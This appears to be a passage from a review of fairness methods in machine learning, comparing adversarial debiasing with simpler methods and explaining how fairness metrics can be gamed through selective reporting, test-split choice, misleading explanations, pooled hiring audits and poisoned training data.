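Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models to find out when debiasing fails (*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, 2021). Besides the Adult data, they used handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and a blue background stood for the disadvantaged group. This let them control exactly how rare the group was and how strongly it correlated with the answer.

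The researchers tested seven versions of three adversarial training methods and compared them only with ordinary networks. As they cut the share of blue backgrounds in the training data from 50% to 0.1%, every model became less fair and less accurate on images with blue backgrounds. Bias also grew when the background predicted the answer more reliably. The evaluation was generous because the researchers used the test data to choose the best setting for each measure separately. The accuracy and fairness reported for a method could therefore come from two different models, so a developer might not get both at once.

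*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) compared adversarial training with a simpler method, domain-independent training, which shares one image-processing network across groups but gives each group its own final classifier. In the study's main test, the stand-in for a protected attribute was whether a photograph was in color, and some kinds of object appeared mostly in color while others appeared mostly in black and white. Adversarial training lowered a probe's accuracy at predicting color from 99.0% to 78.2%, but it also blurred the boundaries between kinds of object. Domain-independent training performed best of all the methods in the study. However, it is not designed to hide the group, and using a separate classifier for each group raises the same legal questions as using a separate cutoff for each group.

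The most thorough recent comparison on images is *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026). They tuned an ordinary network and 13 other methods separately on each of seven datasets, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. For each method, they checked whether each group's results were better or worse than with the tuned ordinary network. The table shows how many datasets had each result for five of the methods.

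| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-served group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-served group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to training images | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping similar cases across groups (FSCL) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Direct penalty on the gap | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

RandAugment, in the first row, randomly alters training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colors. It wasn't designed for fairness and needs no group labels. Its gains were often tiny, and the accuracy gap between the groups widened on five of the seven datasets because the better-served group gained more.

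LAFTR's results varied the most. On one dataset, where the task was to tell whether a person's face was visible, it raised accuracy for the worse-served sex from 64.3% to 68.6%, the best result of any method. On photographs of skin lesions, it lowered the AUROC for the worse-served age group from 0.847 to 0.817. On three other datasets it helped only the group that was already doing better.

The direct penalty looks bad in this table partly because it was designed for a different goal. On celebrity photographs, it raised the equalized-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9 out of 100, while LAFTR scored 81.2. A developer who must equalize error rates could reasonably prefer the penalty there, even though both groups' overall accuracy fell by about a point.

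### Image classifiers built on named concepts

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) applied an adversary to a model whose reasoning people can partly inspect. The model first scores an image for concepts such as "a stove" or "a kitchen", then uses those scores to predict what the person is doing, such as frying. This should keep it from relying on the person's face or clothes, but many weak concept scores together still revealed gender.

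The researchers measured bias amplification, which is how much more the model's answers reveal about gender than the true answers do. Before comparing the two, they added enough random errors to the true answers to match the model's performance. They tested an ordinary network, a concept model with few connections, and a concept model that kept only the highest concept scores for each image. Each cell gives the result without an adversary and then with one.

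| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.1% / 42.8% | 8.7% / 7.2% |
| Concept model with few connections | 41.5% / 40.1% | 8.2% / 6.9% |
| Concept model with only the highest scores | 43.4% / 42.7% | 7.8% / 6.3% |

Tong and colleagues report a 28% reduction in bias. That figure compares the ordinary network without an adversary to the last concept model with one, so it includes the benefit of switching models. Adding the adversary to the last concept model reduced its bias amplification by about 20%, from 7.84% to 6.29%.

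The adversary also did better than ignoring the 50 concepts that best predicted gender, which reduced bias amplification by only 0.5 percentage points for about the same loss of accuracy. Retraining the model without biased concepts did not help at all, because the remaining concepts could still reveal gender. The researchers did not test reweighing or a direct penalty, so a simpler method might have matched the adversary.

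### Twenty thousand loan applications

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared adversarial debiasing with reweighing. The data were 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Alcarva measured fairness by the disparate-impact ratio, the ratio of approval rates used in the 80 percent rule.

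| Model | AUROC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no correction | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, no correction | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Reweighing | 0.011 lower than before | 0.85 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Both corrections raised the ratio above 80%, to practically the same value. Their effects on AUROC are harder to compare, because the abstract gives the loss for reweighing but only the final value for the adversary, and doesn't name the starting model for either. The adversary's final AUROC of 0.765 is higher than the logistic regression's, so it probably started from a more accurate model. If that was the neural network, the adversary lowered AUROC by 0.027, more than twice the loss from reweighing. But if reweighing started from the logistic regression, its final AUROC was only 0.723, and the adversarial model was more accurate.

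The improvement in the ratio also depends on the starting model. An increase from 0.58 to 0.84 is much larger than one from 0.67 to 0.85. Either way, a lender has no reason, based on this study, to start with an adversary, because reweighing reached the same ratio with an ordinary training run.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how well researchers tuned the adversary. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, adversarial debiasing on the Adult data gave an accuracy of 81.6% and an average gap in selection rates of 16.3 percentage points, while the paper's own penalty gave 83.0% and 2.1 points. But Han and colleagues' ordinary network had an accuracy of 85.4% and a gap of 16.7 points on the same data, so the adversary in the first paper seems to have reduced accuracy and corrected almost nothing. Zhao and Gordon's adversary cut the gap to 3.2 points. The studies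 may have prepared the data differently, but the first paper's comparison reflects one badly working adversary more than the method itself.

The weight on the adversary's loss can matter just as much. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) covers models that predict student performance, with gender as the protected attribute. Weights below 0.3 changed the results no more than a different random start did. At a weight of 1, one model's AUROC fell from 0.839 to 0.711 and its gender gap almost disappeared, while the other models still changed little. Researchers who tried only the low weights would conclude that the adversary does nothing, while those who tried only that one model at a weight of 1 would conclude that the adversary ruins predictions.

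The strongest alternatives to adversarial debiasing depend on the type of data. On tabular data, boosted trees and adjusted cutoffs take little compute and are hard to outperform. On images, developers already use neural networks, so adding an adversary doesn't require switching to a weaker model, and HSIC loses some of its advantage. But the predictor can also encode the group in many ways when it works with images, which makes the adversary's task harder.

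The correlation between the protected attribute and the outcome matters most when it differs between the training and test data, which is why adversaries raised accuracy on the happy and sad tweets but lowered it on the Adult data. Tan and colleagues likewise found that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on photographs of birds, where the misleading clue was the background, but rarely did so on the six datasets about people. They warn that tests like the bird test can make methods look more effective than they are.

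### When an adversary earns its extra cost

A developer working with a table of records should start with a well-tuned ordinary model, then try reweighing, a direct penalty and, where the law allows it, adjusting the cutoffs for each group. For a single yes-or-no decision with a few well-defined groups, these methods will often be enough, and the benchmarks give little reason to expect an adversary to beat all of them.

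The case for an adversary is strongest when other people will reuse the model's representation for tasks that the developer can't predict. Reweighing and penalties on the output aim to correct only the original task. In Madras and colleagues' medical experiment, LAFTR left smaller gaps on new tasks, on average, than a direct penalty or an adversary on the outputs. A developer should still try applying HSIC to the representation, since it could provide some of the same protection with steadier training.

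An adversary is also worth testing when the protected attribute has many values or is continuous, such as age, because separate cutoffs and weights for every value become impractical. It can also help when group labels are scarce, because reweighing requires a group label for every example it adjusts, while an adversary can work with a few hundred labels, as in Beutel and colleagues' experiments. A direct penalty can also use a small labeled sample, so scarce labels are not necessarily a reason to choose an adversary over a penalty.

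In all of these cases, the developer needs enough computing time to train each method several times at several strengths. Adversarial debiasing is worth using if it produces a more accurate model than the best simpler method at the required level of fairness, and the difference is larger than the variation between runs. An advantage that appears only in its best run isn't enough, because the developer can't count on repeating it when retraining the model on new data.

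## How fairness scores are gamed

A developer who reports only the best of several runs makes a method look fairer than it is, even if every published number is correct. Fairness scores can also mislead when a model learns to satisfy the adversary with useless answers, or when outsiders corrupt the data. Some of this is deliberate, but much of it happens to developers who are trying to be fair.

### Useless answers that satisfy the adversary

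Suppose the lender in the loan example flips a coin for each applicant. It approves half of each group, including half of the people who would repay and half of those who would default. This satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and no adversary can predict an applicant's group from the decision better than chance, but half of the decisions are wrong. The problem is visible in precision, the share of approved applicants who would repay, which is just the base rate of 50% in group 1 and 20% in group 2.

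A coin flip gives every group the same chance of each prediction whatever the true outcomes are, so fairness criteria do not rule it out. Sanford and colleagues predict forest cover from satellite images and want the errors to be uncorrelated with a variable such as the presence of a road. They warned that a coin flip would satisfy this constraint too, but it would not if there is less forest near roads, because it would then overestimate forest more often there.

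A classifier that gives everyone the same answer also passes these tests. Yet *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, found only four that used such a constant classifier as a baseline. Most experiments (254 of 308) used the original model as a baseline, and that comparison can't show whether a constant classifier would have looked just as fair.

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports what looks like a near-collapse of this kind. On the Adult data, an adversary cut the gap in selection rates between women and men from 21.8 percentage points to 0.3. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%, about what a model would get by predicting that nobody is a high earner. But collapse isn't inevitable. On a newer census dataset, the same method cut a 9.1-point gap to 0.3 points, and accuracy fell by only 3.4 points.

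Random decisions are harder to spot than identical ones, because a model can decide some cases well and the rest more or less at random. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) showed that methods tuned only for accuracy and group fairness can make equally good models disagree more about individuals. If a coin toss decides half of all applications, two copies of a model trained from different random starts will disagree about a quarter of the applicants, even if both approve the same share of every group.

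A developer can detect these problems by comparing the model with a constant and a coin flip, and by training it from several random starts. The developer should report the results of every run and the share of people whose decision changes between runs. Long and colleagues also propose combining several models to make decisions more consistent. This helps applicants who would otherwise depend on one arbitrary training run, although the decisions can still be wrong.

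### Scores that look equal until someone sets a cutoff

Han and colleagues give a small example of how equal averages can mislead. In Group 1, four people score 0.4 and one scores 0.9. In Group 2, all six people score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so a penalty on the difference in average scores would be zero. The table shows whom a lender would approve.

| Cutoff | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved |
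|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0% |

The averages match because a group's average score equals its selection rate averaged over every cutoff from 0 to 1. For cutoffs between 0.4 and 0.5, group 2 is ahead by 80 points. Between 0.5 and 0.9, group 1 is ahead by 20 points over a range four times as wide, so the two differences cancel. Han and colleagues propose averaging the size of the gap and ignoring its direction:

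average over all cutoffs *t* of |P(*S* ≥ *t* | *A* = 1) − P(*S* ≥ *t* | *A* = 2)|

Here the result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16, and it can be zero only if the scores have the same distribution in both groups.

On real data from the Adult dataset, a direct penalty cut the gap in average scores by 95%, from 25.9 points to 1.3, but cut the gap in selection rates at a cutoff of 0.5 by only 29%, from 21.8 points to 15.6. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg, 2020) found this weakness in many methods that replace a fairness criterion with an easier one during training. A model can satisfy the easier criterion and still be "surprisingly unfair".

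An adversary that receives the full scores should in theory detect such differences, but a weak one may not. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.51 and everyone in group 2 scores 0.49. A cutoff of 0.5 approves all of group 1 and nobody in group 2. If the adversary is a logistic regression centered on 0.5, with a weight of 1 on the score, its loss is 0.688, barely below the 0.693 it would get by guessing. Han and colleagues' measure would also be reassuringly low, at 0.02.

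Something similar may have happened in their Adult experiment with the adversary. They also measured how much the two groups' score distributions differed, on a scale from 0 for identical to 200% for no overlap. The difference was 99% without the adversary and 88% with it, though it varied greatly between runs. By the bound described earlier for fair normalizing flows, a difference of 88% would let someone guess a person's sex from the score with a balanced accuracy of up to 72%. So although the selection rates were almost equal at a cutoff of 0.5, they may not be at a lower one.

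A gap that jumps when the cutoff moves slightly is the clearest sign of this problem. A good safeguard, described in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), is to fix the cutoff before training. The cutoff can be based on how serious each kind of error is or on a legal rule. If neither is available, the developer can choose it with an ordinary model on validation data and then use the same cutoff for every method. The paper also reports results for its own method retrained for nine cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9, with five random starts each and every model checked at the cutoff it was trained for. An organization that has to move its cutoff, such as a college whose number of places changes each year, should report the gap over the whole range it might use.

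### Choosing the metric and the test sample

Both lenders in the loan example could advertise a perfect fairness score. The first would report its equal error rates and omit its 21-point gap in approvals, while the second would report its equal approval rates and omit its error rates. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) applies its title to this selective reporting and to adding or dropping protected attributes until the results look good. Disagreement over metrics doesn't prove bad faith, and the paper says it can't accuse either ProPublica or Northpointe of intentional hacking in the COMPAS dispute.

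Developers can also game a fairness score through their choice of cutoff. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the cutoff brought the gap in false positive rates close to zero, but it brought the gap in false negative rates close to 100 points and sharply reduced accuracy for the worst-served group. With a very high cutoff, a model marks few people as positive, so there are few false positives in any group. A developer who reported only the gap in false positive rates could present a very unequal model as fair.

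*One Model Many Scores* (2023) found that evaluating the same model in different ways can greatly change its fairness score. The paper recommends a multiverse analysis, which calculates the score under every reasonable combination of evaluation choices. With three ways to treat missing data, four ways to define the groups and two cutoffs, researchers would publish 24 scores instead of one.

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) examines the choice of test sample. The title is short for "discrimination hacking" and is based on "p-hacking", in which researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until a result looks statistically significant. The team trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage data with a method meant to equalize selection rates between women and men, repeating this for ten random splits into training and test data. In a separate experiment, they trained models on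 data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested them both there and in a more rural area nearby. The table gives gaps in selection rates, in percentage points.

| Model | Average of ten splits | Logistic regression's best split | Suffolk County | More rural area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 30.6 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
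| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

On a set of German credit records, logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average, but one of the ten data splits made it look like the fairest. Its fairness gap averaged 9.2 points but was only 0.8 on its best split. If each split has a 10% chance of giving a flattering result, someone who tries ten independent splits will get at least one such result 65% of the time.

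Outside Suffolk County, every model's gap widened even though its accuracy rose, from 82% to 92% for logistic regression. A bank that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model was working better, so developers should report results for each site separately.

Trying many models is legitimate in itself. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) points out that equally accurate models often make different individual decisions, so a company that searches can almost certainly find one with a smaller disparity than its current model. Black and colleagues also think this flexibility is worth using. But as with tuning α, the company should measure the chosen model's disparity on data it didn't use to choose the model.

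Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance, record every analysis they run, and publish confidence intervals. They note that US courts have long required people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity isn't due to chance, and argue that companies claiming to be fair should meet a comparable standard.

They also suggest that regulators keep their own test data. A regulator could run a lender's model on hypothetical applicants the lender has never seen, much as bank supervisors test banks against scenarios they don't announce beforehand. Developers can still gradually fit their models to a hidden test if they learn their score each time, so the regulator would need to change the data regularly or use several sets. It should also limit how often a company can take the test.

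### Explanations that hide an unfair model

A company can also leave its model unchanged and publish a misleading explanation of it. The explanation can be a short list of rules that imitates a complicated model's decisions, which the company offers to auditors or to people who complain. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) examines whether such rules can imitate a model closely while appearing much fairer.

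| Data | Agreement between rules and model | Selection gap, model | Selection gap, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 90.8% | 13 points | 5.8 points |
| COMPAS, race | 74.8% | 17 points | 8.0 points |

The Adult rules also produced a misleading result in a tool that ranks inputs by their influence, which placed sex second for the real model and last for the rules. Close agreement between the rules and the model is weak evidence that the model is as fair as the rules, because rules that differ from the model on 9% of each group can move each group's selection rate by up to 9 points, and so change the gap between the groups by up to 18.

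Explanations of single decisions are even weaker evidence of fairness. For each of 2,634 women the Adult model had rejected, the researchers found a set of rules that also rejected her but showed no gap between women and men among the people most similar to her. A rejected applicant cannot tell that such an explanation is misleading, because it is correct about her own case.

In a 2021 follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that misleading rules built to explain decisions about one set of people can also fit decisions about others, and can carry over from one model to another. Testing an explanation on new people may therefore not reveal that it is misleading. They propose calculating how much the gap varies among all the explanations that closely imitate a model. If the range is wide, a company can easily choose a flattering explanation.

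An auditor with access to the model can run a more direct test by comparing the gap in the model's own decisions with the gap the explanation implies. The auditor should choose the people for this test, and the company should have to show that the model it submits is the one it uses.

### Hiring tools that pass overall and fail for particular jobs

Pooling results can unintentionally hide disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company whose models recommend or reject job applicants based on how they play online games. The data covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

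Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the tool passes the 80 percent rule. An earlier study by the company's researchers also reported pooled figures and found no problem.

Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position with at least 30 applicants from the group who had reported their race. A position failed if a group's rate was below 80% of the highest group's and the difference was statistically significant. They tightened the significance test because checking hundreds of positions produces some false alarms.

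| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Share of positions that failed | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Additional recommendations at the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Without the tighter test, 17.6% of positions would have failed for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper these are shares of applications.

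The summary uses warehouse and finance jobs to show how pooling hides a disparity. Suppose a vendor recommends 60% of White applicants for both, but 70% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 40% for finance jobs. If equal numbers apply for each, the pooled rates are 60% and 55%, a ratio of 92%. In finance the ratio is only 67%. Grouping positions by occupation doesn't solve this. In computer and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 81% overall, yet 17% of the 48 positions tested failed.

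These results are striking because pymetrics says it tries to debias each model before use. Researchers it funded confirmed that it had constrained seven of its models this way during training. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that the people in the training data differ from those who later apply. The company trains each model on at least 50 of the employer's current staff and on random profiles from its database.

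The study doesn't show that pymetrics manipulated its results or that any employer broke the law. It doesn't measure how well applicants would have done the jobs, and it covers only one vendor, whose games may give different results from other methods, such as résumé screening. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues think they have underestimated the problem, partly because they had to exclude positions with too few applicants who reported their race.

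One recommendation is that auditors check every position separately. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its official example seems to merge data from different positions and employers. Employers can't safely rely on a vendor's merged audit, because the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor", as Sarah Bana says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). Vendors may be exposed too, since a judge in a case against the software company Workday has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat the vendor as an employer. An employer should therefore ask for results for its own positions, with the number of applicants behind each figure.

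Even auditing each position separately misses people whom the same vendor's models reject for every job they apply to. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce.

### Corrupted training data

People outside the company can also deliberately corrupt a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. Researchers have shown in experiments that this can widen the gaps between groups. Models trained on public records, user reports or purchased data are more exposed than those trained on records that one organization controls.

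Small groups are especially vulnerable to false records. If ten of 1,000 records have false outcomes, a model's measured accuracy can change by at most one percentage point. But if all ten belong to a group of 50 people, a fifth of that group's outcomes are wrong. An adversary may not help, because it treats the recorded data as correct. An equalized-odds adversary can push the predictor toward false outcomes, as happened with the biased managers, and if the group labels are false, it equalizes results between the wrong sets of people.

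One warning sign is a gap that widens after new data arrives while overall accuracy stays the same. Another is a source whose outcomes for one group differ sharply from those in every other source. Both can have innocent causes, such as a real change in who applies, so the developer should retrain the model without the suspect records and compare each group's error rates before drawing a conclusion.

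A developer who wants to make that comparison needs to record where each example came from, restrict who can change labels, and keep dated copies of the data. The test data also has to come from a separate source, because if the same corruption affects both training and test data, a model that has learned the false outcomes will appear accurate and fair. A hospital or bank can reduce this risk by having another organization collect and hold a test set with verified outcomes and enough people from each small group to measure the model's error rates for that group.
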